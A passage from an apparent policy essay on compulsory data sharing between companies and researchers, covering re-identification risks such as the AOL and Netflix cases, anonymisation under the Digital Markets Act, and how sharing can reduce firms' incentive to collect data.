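Open data would not necessarily narrow the gap between universities and companies. Nagaraj also found that Landsat coverage nearly doubled the rate of major gold discoveries in a region, so the images were valuable to mining firms too. Google and Huawei used Europe's free weather archive before most universities did. Companies with more compute and engineers may gain more than universities from the same public release. Universities could still do research that was impossible before, even if they fell further behind.

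### What sharing costs

Removing names does not make records anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million search queries from about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters identified one user from her searches. Narayanan and Shmatikov later showed that eight of a Netflix customer's film ratings and their approximate dates were enough to pick out that customer's record 99 percent of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

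The most useful records are often the hardest to protect. Cliqz gained most from additional data on rare queries, but these are also the most likely to identify the people who typed them. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. DuckDuckGo, one such rival, complained in 2024 that Google's anonymisation method would leave out about 99 percent of queries. A secure data room avoids this problem better than a public release because researchers can work with the rare queries and take away only the results.

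Compulsory sharing might also discourage companies from collecting data. Suppose a dataset costs *c* to collect, would be worth *v* to the company if kept private, and loses a fraction *s* of that value when shared. The company will collect the data only if (1 − *s*)*v* is larger than *c*. A robot maker that expects recordings costing 1 billion dollars to be worth 1.3 billion would give up the project if sharing removed 30 percent of their value. But search logs of the same value that cost 10 million dollars to keep would still be worth keeping if sharing removed 90 percent.

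Compulsory access is therefore easier to justify for records that a service produces anyway than for data a company has paid people to make. But a company might respond by deleting its logs sooner or recording less detail. Delaying access by a year or two would protect more of the company's return but make the data less useful for studying products that change every few months.

Allowing access only for non-commercial research would also reduce the loss, because a university that publishes a paper does not take customers from the firm. This limit may be hard to enforce, because academic projects can become companies, as Chatbot Arena did.
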